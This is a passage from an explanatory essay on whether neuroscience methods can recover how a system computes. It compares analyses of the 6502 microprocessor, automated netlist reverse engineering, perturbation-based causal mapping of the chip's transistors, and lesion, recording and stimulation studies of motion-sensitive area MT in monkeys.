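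Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, which adds further selection. If someone tried every number from four to eight, they would examine 30 components and 750 correlations before choosing which analysis to report. Once a researcher has chosen the number because the components look familiar, that familiarity is no longer independent evidence that the method works. It would be safer to choose the number by how well the components predict data left out of the fit, write down the expected matches, and then check them in a different game.

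Jonas and Kording state both choices openly, and they were deliberately testing the naive use of these methods. The chip's design also independently confirms that the signals they matched are important. A researcher studying a brain would have no such list of 25 signals. They would probably compare the components with the stimuli and movements they had measured, and might ignore any component that matched none of these.

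Finding the clock did not require such a large recording either. In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording note that the clock and read/write signals are global, so cruder recordings could probably have revealed them. The processor sends both clock phases and the read/write signal out through its pins, so anyone with a probe can measure them without opening the chip.

Jonas and Kording see ways to improve the analysis. The recording covered only the startup of three games, so many of the chip's operations may have occurred rarely or not at all. The method is also linear. It approximates each transistor's activity by a weighted sum, which describes the adder's sum bit poorly. In the slides, Kording asks for far more data, many more states and nonlinear methods.

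### Variables without a hierarchy

The recordings therefore yielded some real variables, namely the clock phases and the read/write signal, and some true links between regions. But the names of those regions came from Jonas and Kording's knowledge of the chip. They knew where the decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator were, and averaged activity over those areas. The arithmetic unit was not among the five regions, so even a perfect Granger analysis could not have shown that the result of an addition passes through it on the way to the accumulator.

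A later model of the same chip shows the missing hierarchy more clearly. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) represents the 6502 at the levels of transistors, logic gates and instructions. The contents of the registers and the status flags connect these levels. If the accumulator holds 4 at the instruction level, it also holds 4 in the transistor simulation, and an instruction should change it in the same way in both. Individual transistors and gates are not among these shared variables.

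None of the recording analyses produced a variable of this kind. The data contained every bit of the accumulator at every step, but no analysis combined those eight bits into a number or showed that the decoder's control lines determine when that number changes. A researcher relying on these analyses could describe the chip's rhythm and memory traffic in detail without learning that it adds.

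## Why the methods fell short, and how engineers recovered the chip's logic

None of these analyses showed that the chip adds, perhaps because Jonas and Kording used the methods naively, chose too narrow a behaviour, measured the lesions too coarsely, or searched without knowing what to look for. The chip may also be too unlike a brain for the comparison to be fair.

### Testing the explanations

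Jonas and Kording accept that their analysis was naive, since they set out to test standard methods as graduate students learn them. A more careful analyst would have avoided some mistakes, such as choosing the number of components because the result looked familiar. But even a flawless tuning curve or Granger analysis does not describe a procedure such as adding with a carry.

The behaviour was narrow. Jonas and Kording reply that a player would have added little, since the only input would have been a joystick and a few switches. Custom code would have given experimenters much more control over what the chip did. Suppose one program repeatedly adds two numbers and another repeatedly applies a logical AND, which compares the numbers bit by bit and never carries. Both programs need the clock, the program counter and the decoder, so lesions there should stop both. A lesion in the circuits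 that pass a carry from column to column should affect only the addition.

The narrow behaviour and coarse readout made the lesion study less informative, but something else must have limited the other analyses. The wiring analysis used no behaviour at all, and the recordings captured every transistor at every step.

The lack of a hypothesis affected all the methods. Jonas and Kording write that better theories "could most obviously have helped", since they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They think testing the right structure is reasonably easy once someone has proposed it, but proposing it is the difficulty with the brain. The number of possible models is enormous, and most of the data for choosing between them come from these same methods. If the brain is simple, someone may guess a good model and refine it by trying to falsify it, but they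 warn that this approach may never converge if the brain isn't simple.

A remaining objection is that a chip is not a brain. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post about the study, says that the largest brain projects assume the brain resembles a supercomputer. Anyone who shares that assumption can hardly dismiss the chip as irrelevant. Jonas and Kording are more cautious about the resemblance, but they list features of brains that should cause the same problems for the methods. For example, brain rhythms may act as clocks, and even in the primary visual cortex very different cells lie side by side.

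In a Stanford commentary, Tyler Benster develops this difference using an experiment by Vladimirov and colleagues on larval zebrafish. They recorded nearly all of the animal's neurons while it swam against an apparent current, then used a laser to destroy small groups of cells tuned to movement. The effects varied a lot, and after they damaged one area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. Benster infers that lesions tend to adjust an animal's behaviour but crash a computer, so mapping modules may teach us more about brains than about computers. This is a fair reason to expect lesions to be more informative in animals, but it does not show that they reveal a computation. Benster concedes that the same experiment on a whole microprocessor would teach us nothing about how it functions.

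His better argument is that experimenters should control the circuit directly. He proposes to work up from the single-transistor experiment mentioned earlier to logic gates, and then to small circuits such as adders, setting the state of each circuit and observing its output. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results could give the hierarchy that an electrical engineer would want. This is the strongest criticism of the study, because Jonas and Kording left out this experiment and it would probably succeed on the chip. A circuit with three inputs and no memory needs only eight trials. An eight-bit adder has 17 inputs, counting the incoming carry, so it needs 131,072 trials, which is still manageable in simulation.

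The proposal assumes that the experimenter knows where each circuit begins and ends. Someone who drives half an adder together with part of a neighbouring register will get a truth table that makes little sense. Jonas and Kording seem to agree with much of this. They suggest that researchers might find an adder if they understood binary encoding and could control the inputs and outputs of one small region, as physiologists do with a slice of brain tissue. Benster asks what the brain's modules are, and notes that nobody knows whether a hierarchy can summarise the brain.

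Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". One way to check this is to look at engineers who study the same kind of object with a different approach, starting from the chip's wiring.

### From silicon to the overflow flag

In *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013), Ken Shirriff works through the small circuit in the 6502 that computes the overflow flag. *The 6502 overflow flag explained mathematically* (2012) calls this status bit "a source of myth and confusion".

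A byte can stand for an unsigned number from 0 to 255 or a signed number from −128 to 127. In a signed number, a 1 in the top bit means the number is negative. Adding 80 (01010000) to itself gives 10100000, which is 160 if the byte is unsigned but −96 if it is signed. When a signed sum falls outside the signed range, as it does here, the processor sets the overflow flag so that the program can detect the error.

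Shirriff first locates the circuit on the photograph of the chip. The arithmetic unit and the registers lie in the lower half, in eight horizontal strips, one for each bit. The overflow logic is in the strip for the top bit. He then traces three layers: conducting regions of silicon at the bottom, polysilicon lines in the middle, and metal wires on top. Each transistor sits where a polysilicon line crosses a gap between two conducting regions.

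The circuit has three inputs: the top bits of the two numbers (A7 and B7) and the carry into the top column (C6). Its transistors form four gates.

1. A NAND gate, built as described earlier, combines A7 and B7.
2. Two transistors side by side, with a pull-up, compute A7 NOR B7. Either transistor can connect the output to ground, so it is 1 only if both bits are 0.
3. Another NOR gate combines the carry with the output of the NAND gate. Its output is 1 only if A7 and B7 are both 1 and the carry is 0.
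4. The last gate has three transistors and a pull-up. Its output falls to 0 if the third gate gives 1, or if A7 NOR B7 and the carry are both 1.

The final output is the inverse of the flag, so the flag itself is

V = (A7 AND B7 AND NOT C6) OR (NOT A7 AND NOT B7 AND C6)

It is 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, when two negative numbers have a sum that looks positive or two positive numbers have a sum that looks negative. The whole circuit takes 13 transistors, counting the pull-ups, and the arithmetic unit already needs the first two gates for other purposes.

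One reader of Shirriff's article was confused that the formula sets the flag when A7 and B7 are 0 and C6 is 1. He asked whether he had made a mistake in the logic or misunderstood what the flag means. Shirriff replied with the example of 80 + 80, which does overflow. The reader had evaluated the formula correctly, but he could not tell whether the result was right without knowing what the bits represented. Researchers can face the same problem with a brain or an artificial network, even if they have its complete truth table.

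The circuit also shows why a lesion needs a good readout. Forcing on the last gate's transistor that responds to the third gate would hold the output at 0, so the chip would set its overflow flag after every addition. A game that doesn't read the flag during startup would still draw its first frame, so Jonas and Kording's test would count the transistor as unnecessary. An experimenter who watched the flag would notice the fault after one ordinary addition.

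Before he began, Shirriff knew that the processor has an overflow flag, where to find it and what formula it should follow. The Visual6502 team had already recovered the transistors. Shirriff's analysis explains the circuit but does not show that anyone could have discovered its function without this knowledge. Automated methods offer a harder test of whether that is possible because they start without labels.

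### Matching circuits against a library

Engineers may want to recover a chip's function from its wiring to check whether a rival copied their company's design, or whether a factory added a malicious circuit, known as a hardware Trojan. In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013) start with a list of logic gates and their connections, with no module names or boundaries. The only other information they use is what a datasheet provides, which is a brief description of what the chip does and what its pins are for.

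Their program begins with bitslices, small functions that a circuit repeats for each bit of a number. For every gate, it lists the sets of up to six wires whose values fully determine the gate's output. A typical gate has between 15 and 35 such sets. Each set gives a truth table, which the program compares with a library, ignoring the order of the inputs. One entry is the carry of a one-bit adder:

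carry = ab + bc + ca

where multiplication means AND and addition means OR.

Comparing truth tables rather than arrangements of gates lets the program recognise different circuits that compute the same function. For example, a designer could also detect overflow by checking whether the carry into the top column differs from the carry out of it. That circuit would use different gates but give the same output for every combination of A7, B7 and C6.

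The program then joins matching pieces. If each slice in a row passes its carry to the next, the row is probably a multi-bit adder. If many slices each select one of two inputs and share a control wire, together they probably form a multiplexer that selects between two multi-bit numbers. Subramanyan and colleagues found 37 adders or subtractors and 140 multiplexers in a floating-point arithmetic unit. Wires that enter or leave such a component together probably carry a single number, and the program follows them through the surrounding logic to find more numbers and more candidate components.

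The same gate often ends up in several candidates. To choose between them, the program gives each candidate i a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if it keeps the candidate and 0 if not. If Sᵢ is the number of gates in the candidate, the program maximises

Σᵢ xᵢ Sᵢ

on the condition that no gate belongs to more than one of the candidates it keeps. A more flexible version can also keep part of a candidate, for instance three bits of a five-bit multiplexer.

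Across eight test designs, the identified components covered between 45 and 93 per cent of the gates. Coverage was highest for a 16-bit processor, and the slowest analysis took a little over three minutes. Subramanyan and colleagues also analysed a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 logic elements. They removed redundant elements, leaving 168,730, and divided the chip into parts using the separate reset wires of its seven cores. The identified components covered 68 per cent of the remaining gates.

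Coverage can overstate understanding, though, because it counts every gate that falls within some identified component, even if the result is a list of thousands of small multiplexers. The methods target the parts that store and combine numbers, because these are regular. They do much worse on irregular control logic, which is why coverage was lower in the small designs. They would probably find the 6502's adder well before they explained its control section.

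Larger components also required more specific knowledge. To find the arithmetic logic unit of an 8051 processor, Subramanyan and colleagues had to know exactly which operations it performs. On the large chip, they found one 12,000-gate structure only because they knew that the chip contained a display controller and wrote an algorithm to look for the circuit that reads its image memory.

Subramanyan and colleagues also planted a Trojan in the 8051. After five XOR instructions in a row, it replaced every later result sent to the accumulator with zero. In the altered design, the program found an extra counter and a circuit that could force the arithmetic unit's output to zero. They argue that an analyst could easily connect the two and recognise a kill switch. That seems plausible, but a test in which an analyst found the Trojan without knowing it was there would be stronger evidence.

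The program does all this without recordings or lesions. In 2017 Jonas and Kording wrote that no algorithm could get from a nervous system's anatomy to its function in a way that went considerably beyond sorting cells into types. Subramanyan and colleagues had published such algorithms for digital circuits four years earlier. Those algorithms took as input the same kind of wiring diagram that Jonas and Kording had used to sort transistors into five types.

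### Grouping bits into registers

In most modern chips, each stored bit sits in a flip-flop, a circuit that updates only when the clock ticks. The netlist doesn't show which flip-flops belong to the same register, the group that stores a number. Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* with a program called DANA. It ignores what the logic between flip-flops computes and keeps only a map of which flip-flops can influence which others.

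DANA starts with each flip-flop in its own group, then merges and splits the groups using clues such as whether flip-flops share control signals or receive data from the same places. Any one clue can mislead, since unrelated registers may share a reset wire, for example. DANA therefore applies the clues in many different pairs and takes a vote among the resulting groupings, favouring those that leave few bits in groups smaller than eight. It repeats the process until the result stops changing. An analyst can also supply expected register sizes, which the vote then favours.

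Albartus and colleagues used two scores to compare the groups with the designers' own register names. Purity is the proportion of flip-flops that belong to the most common true register in their group. A program could score a perfect 1 simply by putting every flip-flop in its own group. Normalised mutual information also runs from 0 to 1, but it falls if the program splits a register across groups. The table gives both scores for five of the nine designs, in the versions for custom-made chips.

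| Design | Mutual information / purity, no hint | With expected register sizes |
|---|---|---|
| DES encryption | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| SHA-3 hashing | 0.67 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 |
| open8, an 8-bit processor | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| ibex, a 32-bit processor | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| OpenTitan, a complete security chip | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.91 |

In the DES circuit, DANA had merged a 56-bit key with two 32-bit halves of the data. Purity was low because the largest true register made up only 56 of the group's 120 bits, or 47 per cent. Given the expected register sizes, DANA could separate the three. Knowing the sizes made almost no difference on the processors, because the wiring already gave DANA enough information. The 8-bit processor, with about 200 flip-flops, is the closest of these designs to the 6502.

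Albartus and colleagues used the output to find the encryption circuits in OpenTitan, knowing from its documentation which kinds of encryption it supports. A circuit for AES encryption with a 256-bit key should have a 256-bit register for the key and a 128-bit register for the data. The key should change in every round and affect the data, but the data should never affect the key. One group of registers had these sizes and connections, and it did belong to the AES circuit. As in Jonas and Kording's hypothetical search for an adder, a general idea of the algorithm led to a specific prediction about the wiring.

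To read a group of bits as a number, engineers also need to know their order. *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation* (2024) describes a way to recover it, using a three-bit counter as an example. The lowest bit of a counter flips on every count, the middle bit flips only if the lowest is 1, and the top bit flips only if both of the others are 1. The top bit depends on two other bits, the middle bit on one and the lowest on none, so engineers can work out the order from these dependencies. If two bits in a register don't depend on each other, swapping them doesn't change what the circuit does.

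### How far automation reaches

Later programs need less of this knowledge in explicit form. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) extends DANA to use the arithmetic circuits and memory blocks an analyst has already found, so each discovery helps with the next. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) replaces the hand-written library with a neural network that learns to label each gate with the module it came from. Its training designs include some imperfect ones written by language models. The training labels come from the module boundaries, which the software that builds each circuit keeps at first and removes later. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) also uses a neural network, to look for the registers that store a circuit's position in a sequence of steps, and can handle netlists with millions of gates.

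All these methods rely on some kind of regularity. *Obfuscating the Hierarchy of a Digital IP* (2022) describes a design with many copies of one module, each deliberately built from different gates, and DANA grouped that design's registers incorrectly. The 6502 might also cause difficulties. Its designers worked on paper, whereas Subramanyan et al. and Albartus et al. tested circuits that software had assembled from standard gates, so their scores might not hold for the 6502.

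Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found no program that does the whole job. They divide the analysis of a netlist into four steps: separating it into parts, identifying the parts, recovering the algorithm, and understanding that algorithm in its setting. Most research concerns the first two steps. For the last step, earlier work offers only manual analysis by experts. Nearly all the analysis algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic when the netlist comes from photographs of a chip. *CRESS* (2026), a scheme for rating how exposed a chip is to this kind of analysis, likewise describes the work as exploratory and heavily dependent on the target.

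Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of 18 papers that had working tools and testable claims. They succeeded with seven and failed with eleven, including DANA. Most of the failures were due to missing data or scoring software rather than contradictory results, so they do not refute the reported accuracies. But the evidence for most of those accuracies comes from the developers' own tests.

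### What the engineers had

Even with these limits, the engineers recovered the adders, the registers and the paths between them, which the analyses in the chip study had missed. They also used less information, since a netlist contains no activity data.

One advantage the engineers had was knowing exactly how every gate behaves. This lets an engineer turn a wiring diagram into a set of equations and choose any input, because a program can calculate the circuit's response without running the chip. Jonas and Kording had the same advantage in principle through their simulator, but they mostly didn't use it because neuroscientists lack it. Even if experimenters knew the rule for every neuron, they could control the inputs of only a small part of a brain at a time.

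The engineers also knew what parts to expect. Digital designers have used adders, counters and multiplexers for decades, so a modest library of known parts covers much of almost any chip, and a datasheet narrows the search further. Without a library, an analyst with exact gates and full control could still derive correct truth tables, but would have to work out what each one was for, as the reader puzzled by the overflow formula did. Neuroscience has no comparable catalogue of neural circuits. Researchers who study artificial neural networks do have exact rules and complete control over the inputs, but a network that learned its task need not contain any part an engineer would recognise.

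## Perturbing the same chip to map cause and effect

The engineers' programs recognise parts that are already in a library. Without a library, an experimenter can still change one part of a running system and see what else changes. Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to infer influences from recordings, and their lesion test checked only whether a picture appeared, so neither method measured how changing one part affected the others. In *Learning Causal Discovery*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same simulator to change hundreds of transistors one at a time and measure the effect on all the others. They then tested whether a neural network could infer these effects from recordings of the undisturbed chip. Their 2023 revision put more weight on a stricter score.

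### From wires to causes

The netlist shows which parts connect, but only partly shows which way influence runs. A transistor's control terminal acts on the other two, so that direction is clear. But a transistor that is on joins two wires, and influence can run either way between them. If it joins a register to a shared bus, the netlist doesn't show whether the register is putting its number on the bus or loading a new one from it.

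A connection may also have no influence at a given moment. In a NAND gate, changing the first input does nothing while the second is 0, because the output stays at 1 either way. When Wang and Kording changed transistor 1, no other transistor responded, even though transistor 1 is wired to other parts of the chip. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024), a review that Kording co-wrote, describes the same distinction in neuroscience between the connectome, which consists of the physical connections, and the "effectome", which consists of the influences that brain regions have on one another.

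The netlist would be enough if combined with the rule for a transistor and the state of every wire, since the simulator uses nothing else. Wang and Kording therefore used the simulator to find the influences. For each transistor i, they

1. ran a game normally and recorded every transistor at each small step of the simulation;
2. ran it again with transistor i reversed, forcing it on where it would have been off and off where it would have been on;
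3. compared every other transistor j between the two runs during the half-clock after the change took hold, a half-clock being one of the two phases of the clock.

The effect of i on j is the average difference between the two runs:

ATE(i → j) = E[xⱼ(t | do(xᵢ = p)) − xⱼ(t)]

Here xⱼ(t) is the state of transistor j at step t, 1 for on and 0 for off. The term do(xᵢ = p) means the experimenter sets transistor i to the changed state p, and E is the average over the steps. ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from medical trials. In the revised version, a half-clock has 30 steps. If j is normally on for 10 of them but is on for 25 after the change to i, the effect is 15/30, or 0.5. Wang and Kording count i as a cause of j if the effect is not zero.

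This comparison rules out common causes, which Granger causality could not do. If the clock drives both i and j, it drives them in both runs, so any difference between the runs must come from the change to i. Because the simulator is deterministic, one pair of runs is enough. An animal's brain is never in exactly the same state twice, so a neuroscientist would have to average over many trials.

The short time window matters because a single change could reach much of the chip within a few clock cycles, and the map would then no longer separate direct effects from remote ones. The small time steps matter too, because a recording taken only once per half-clock would often show cause and effect changing together.

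The formula, as the 2022 version defines it, can still miss a real effect because increases and decreases can cancel. If changing i turns j on three steps later as often as it turns j off, the average difference is zero even though i affected j.

### Rare effects that change with time

Many transistors behave identically over a short recording, so Wang and Kording kept only one from each identical set. In one period of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of the 36,000 remaining pairs were causal, or less than 1 per cent. Causal pairs appear to be even rarer in most periods of 128 half-clocks, for which an appendix to the revised version lists roughly 200 among 400 to 600 distinct transistors, which form between 160,000 and 360,000 ordered pairs.

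The map also changes while the program runs. Transistor 452 had different effects on the rest of the chip at half-clocks 704, 832 and 960 of Donkey Kong. The wiring stayed the same but the chip's state changed, and as with the NAND gate, a connection may have an effect in one state and none in another. Some parts have more consistent effects. In the 2022 version, a transistor connected to the clock had a strong influence in all three games.

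The number of causal pairs rose above 400 about every 384 half-clocks. Wang and Kording suspect that the cause is the Atari's video chip, which communicates with the processor at regular intervals but was not part of their analysis. An outside influence like this should not create false effects in the map, because it acts on both runs, but it can change which real effects appear at a given moment. A causal map of the 6502 is therefore valid for a particular state of the chip, and a complete map would require tests in many states.

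### Inferring causes from recordings

Wang and Kording used the cause-and-effect map as the known answer for testing methods that use only recordings. They compared four standard methods with one trained on the map.

Correlation measures how closely two signals rise and fall together, and mutual information measures how much you can learn about one signal from the other, even if the relationship is not linear. The other two methods were Granger causality and LiNGAM, which fits a linear model and uses the shape of the leftover noise to infer which signal is the cause. All four methods compared two transistors at a time.

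The learned method is a transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models. It takes recordings of two transistors over 128 half-clocks, cut into short windows, and estimates the probability that the first influences the second. Wang and Kording trained it on pairs from half of the transistors, using the perturbation results as labels, then tested it on pairs from the other half, giving it only recordings of the undisturbed chip. Because causal pairs are so rare, a network that always predicted "no" would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Wang and Kording therefore used a training rule that gives less weight to pairs the network already classifies confidently.

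No transistor appears in both halves, so the network could not simply memorise which transistors are causes. But the 6502 repeats much of its circuitry for each of the eight bits in a byte, so the test half probably includes close counterparts of transistors in the training half. For example, the transistor that loads bit 3 of a register might be in the training half and the one that loads bit 4 in the test half. Holding out whole circuits, such as the entire arithmetic unit, would have been a harder test.

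### Scoring when causes are rare

Each method gives every pair a score, and a researcher has to decide how high the score must be for the pair to count as causal. Two common measures don't require a single cut-off.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of causal pairs a method finds against the share of non-causal pairs it wrongly accepts, at every cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen causal pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-causal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

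AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are causal, and recall is the share of causal pairs that the method finds. A perfect ranking again gives 1, but guessing gives the proportion of pairs that are causal, about 0.008 if 300 of 36,000 are.

Suppose that a method finds 270 of those 300 causal pairs and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the 35,700 others. That is 1,785 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its 2,055 accepted pairs that are causal, is only 13 per cent. Its AUROC would still look excellent, because AUROC is calculated from the rates of hits and false alarms and doesn't take precision into account.

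On Donkey Kong, the learned method had a mean AUROC of 0.97, against 0.81 to 0.87 for the standard methods. The gap in AUPRC was much larger: the learned method scored 0.48, and the standard methods scored 0.08 to 0.13. The standard methods therefore did much better than guessing, but most of the pairs they ranked highly were not causal.

An AUPRC of 0.48 is not enough to establish whether the learned method can tell cause from effect. Correlation and mutual information give the same score to "i causes j" and "j causes i". If every influence ran one way, a method that found all the linked pairs but ignored direction would have an AUPRC of about 0.5, because half of the causal directions it accepted would be wrong.

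Wang and Kording tested whether the network distinguishes cause from effect by shifting the recording of the affected transistor one half-clock earlier, so that the effect came before its cause. The network then gave the pair a very low probability of being causal. This suggests that it uses the order of events, but the shift also breaks the close timing between the two signals, so a network that detected only nearly simultaneous switching would also give the shifted pair a low probability. Swapping the two recordings without shifting either would distinguish between these explanations.

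Wang and Kording's definition of a cause also favored the learned method. Its labels were based on effects within one half-clock, so it could learn to detect changes on that timescale, while the standard methods were not given the timescale. It could also learn that the delay between cause and effect varies from pair to pair, which Granger causality does not account for.

### Noise and the hard period

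The standard methods had the most trouble with half-clocks 512 to 640 of the recording. This is clear from a test in which Wang and Kording added random noise to the Donkey Kong signals, which are otherwise 0 or 1. The table gives the AUROC and AUPRC for noise of scale 0.3.

| Half-clocks | Correlation | Granger causality | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 128 | 0.95 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.14 | 0.93 / 0.08 |
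| 128 to 256 | 0.89 / 0.12 | 0.89 / 0.11 | 0.95 / 0.04 |
| 384 to 512 | 0.88 / 0.07 | 0.89 / 0.09 | 0.94 / 0.10 |
| 512 to 640 | 0.63 / 0.04 | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.28 |
| 640 to 768 | 0.94 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.08 |

Correlation and Granger causality have almost the same AUROC in every period, and both do badly in the hard one. Mutual information follows the same pattern. Agreement among the three offers limited reassurance, because they all look for similar signs of a link in the same recordings and can fail together. Changing a transistor provides a more independent check.

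The second row shows why AUPRC is necessary. The learned method has the higher AUROC, but its AUPRC is a third of correlation's. At this noise level, the learned method has the best AUPRC in only two of the five periods, and its higher average comes mainly from the hard period. At a noise scale of 0.5, its average AUPRC falls to 0.04, compared with 0.10 for correlation.

Wang and Kording trained the network only on Donkey Kong, but it also outperformed the standard methods on Pitfall and Space Invaders. This suggests that it learned something about the chip rather than about one program. But the periods in the table all lie within the first 768 half-clocks, long before the first visible pixels usually appear. If Wang and Kording tested the other games equally early, all three programs were probably still doing similar preparatory work. A test during play would be more convincing.

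### The need for perturbations

The learned method must be trained on perturbation results from the system it will analyse, or from one very like it. These are easy to get on the simulated chip, but the method is also less necessary there, because anyone who can change half of the transistors can usually change the rest. In a brain, it might be useful when researchers can stimulate some cells but only record from others. They could also use its ranking to choose which cells to stimulate next. Both uses would need many training examples, since training on a single period of the chip's activity gave an AUPRC of only about 0.25.

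Results from other simulated systems are mixed. Wang and Kording trained new versions of the network on NetSim, which imitates brain-imaging data, and on Dream3, which imitates gene networks. On NetSim, the learned method usually scored highest, in one case reaching an AUPRC of 0.95 when no other method exceeded 0.48. But when connection strengths changed over time, it scored 0.31, below correlation's 0.41. On Dream3, with far fewer causal examples to learn from, it scored only 0.04 to 0.06.

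Brains add a further difficulty because, according to Brouillard and colleagues, researchers can record about 3,000 neurons at once, out of many billions, so there are vastly more possible hidden causes than measured signals. They also found that, among 167 machine-learning papers published from 2019 to 2024, fewer than 10 per cent checked methods of this kind by predicting the results of new interventions, even though this test comes closest to what users want to know.

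Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the need for labels from the target system. *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (2026) describes training a model on many time series with known causes, then applying it to a new system with little or no further training. The paper reports that other recent methods generalise poorly when the causal mechanism changes. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) criticises the closest earlier work for using small systems and a narrow range of synthetic data.

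*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tests whether a general forecasting model already contains enough causal knowledge to recover a system's causal structure. The model did so imperfectly on three simple linear systems, and its results improved with further training on data from the relevant domain. The 6502 would be a much harder test, since its gates are nonlinear and their effects depend on the state of the chip.

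### From causes to functions

Even a perfect list of causal pairs would not explain how the chip computes. For example, the overflow flag and the carry out of the top column both depend on the top bits of the two numbers and the carry into that column. The list would therefore show the same causes for both, although the flag signals an error and the carry continues the addition.

Changing one part at a time also misses redundant causes. When both inputs of a NOR gate are 1, either alone is enough to hold the output at 0. Changing only one has no effect, so the map for that moment would list neither as a cause.

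The missing information is partly how the effects change over time. An experimenter who changed each input of the overflow circuit in all eight possible states, much as Benster proposed, would have its truth table. Wang and Kording instead reduced each comparison to a yes or no, which suited their test of causal inference but discarded information about the conditions under which an effect occurs.

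*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a position paper on brains and AI, repeats Jonas and Kording's point about missing theories and adds that the original study did not lack data. The perturbation map partly supports this view. Its causal data are much better than the original study's, yet someone would still have to work out that eight of the transistors' outputs form a number. But the right experiments can also help build such a theory, as the truth table shows.

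*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* instead starts with a description of the 6502's instructions. It uses its three-level model of the chip to test measures of whether a simple model has the same causes and effects as a detailed one. For example, an experimenter could change the accumulator from 4 to 7 at both the instruction and transistor levels, run an instruction that adds 1, and check that both give 8. A mismatch would show that the description was wrong. Unlike the list of causal pairs, this test deals with numbers and operations, but someone must supply the description first.

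## Monkeys judging motion: recording, lesion and stimulation compared

Jonas and Kording could run the chip twice from the same state and change a single transistor in the second run. Researchers can't do that with an animal, and they have no complete wiring diagram of a monkey's brain to check their results against. But they can apply several methods to the same brain area during the same task, and use the result of one to predict the result of another. They have done this since the 1980s with monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is moving.

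In the middle temporal area (MT), lesions, recordings and stimulation all supported the same conclusion about the area's role in judging motion. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), recordings and stimulation suggested that it takes part in the decision, but two studies that silenced it found little or no change in the monkeys' choices.

### The random-dot task

The monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while dots appear in a circular patch on a screen. Each dot lasts only a moment before another replaces it. Some replacements appear a fixed step away from the old dot, always in the same direction, and the others appear at random. The percentage that move in the common direction is the coherence of the display. At 100 per cent the whole patch drifts together, and at 0 per cent it looks like static on a television. The monkey then reports which of two opposite directions the dots moved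 in by looking at one of two targets, and gets a drink if it is right.

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) defines the monkey's threshold as the coherence at which it chooses correctly on 82 per cent of trials. A higher threshold means the monkey needs stronger motion to see the direction.

This task avoids two problems of the chip study. The experimenter chooses the direction and coherence of the motion at random on every trial, instead of leaving the conditions to a game, and the threshold is a graded measure instead of a yes or no.

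MT is a convenient place to look for the signals behind these judgements. More than 90 per cent of its neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, and each covers a limited part of the visual field. Neurons that respond most strongly to similar directions sit together in columns, so a fine electrode can reach a group of them at once.

### Three experiments on MT

Newsome and Pare (1988), in *A selective impairment of motion perception*, tested whether monkeys need MT for the task. They injected a toxin that killed the neurons in 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT in one hemisphere. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the unaffected half served as a control. The next day, the monkey's thresholds in the affected half were three to eight times as high as before, depending on the speed of the dots. Thresholds in the other half had not changed, so tiredness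 or reduced thirst could not explain the impairment. The monkey could also judge the orientation of a faint, stationary pattern in the affected half as well as before. A second monkey gave the same pattern of results.

A lesion alone doesn't show what MT contributes. Newsome and colleagues consider whether MT only supplies a steady, nonspecific drive to another area, which contains the real motion signals. If so, MT would be necessary for judging motion only in the way that the 6502's power pin is necessary for addition.

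Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989), in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, therefore examined whether MT's own signals are good enough for the task. The recordings cover 60 neurons in two monkeys, made while the animals judged dots whose position, speed and direction suited the neuron under study. To compare a neuron with a monkey, the researchers imagined an observer who sees only that neuron's spikes and those of an "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. The observer chooses the direction of whichever fires more. At coherence c, the observer is right with probability

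P(c) = Pr[R_pref(c) > R_null(c)]

where R_pref is the number of spikes on a random trial with motion in the neuron's preferred direction, and R_null is the number on a random trial with motion in the opposite direction. This is the same quantity as the AUROC that Wang and Kording used to score causal pairs.

Plotting this probability against coherence gives the neuron a threshold on the same scale as the monkey's. One typical neuron had a threshold of 4.4 per cent, slightly better than the monkey's 6.1 per cent. For 76 per cent of the neurons, the two thresholds were within a factor of two. MT therefore carries enough information for the judgement, but the monkey could still be using information from somewhere else.

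Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, tested whether the monkey uses these signals. They recorded from a small group of MT neurons to find the group's preferred direction. Then, on a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through the same electrode while the dots were on the screen. Earlier work suggested that this current would directly activate neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip, roughly the scale of a column. If the monkey relies on these neurons, the extra activity should make it choose their preferred direction more often.

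Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites in three animals. At 29 of these 30, the choices shifted towards the preferred direction. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 going towards the preferred direction would have been about 1 in 35 million. The effects could be large. Stimulation was equivalent to adding 7.7 per cent to the coherence in the preferred direction at one site, and 20.1 per cent at another.

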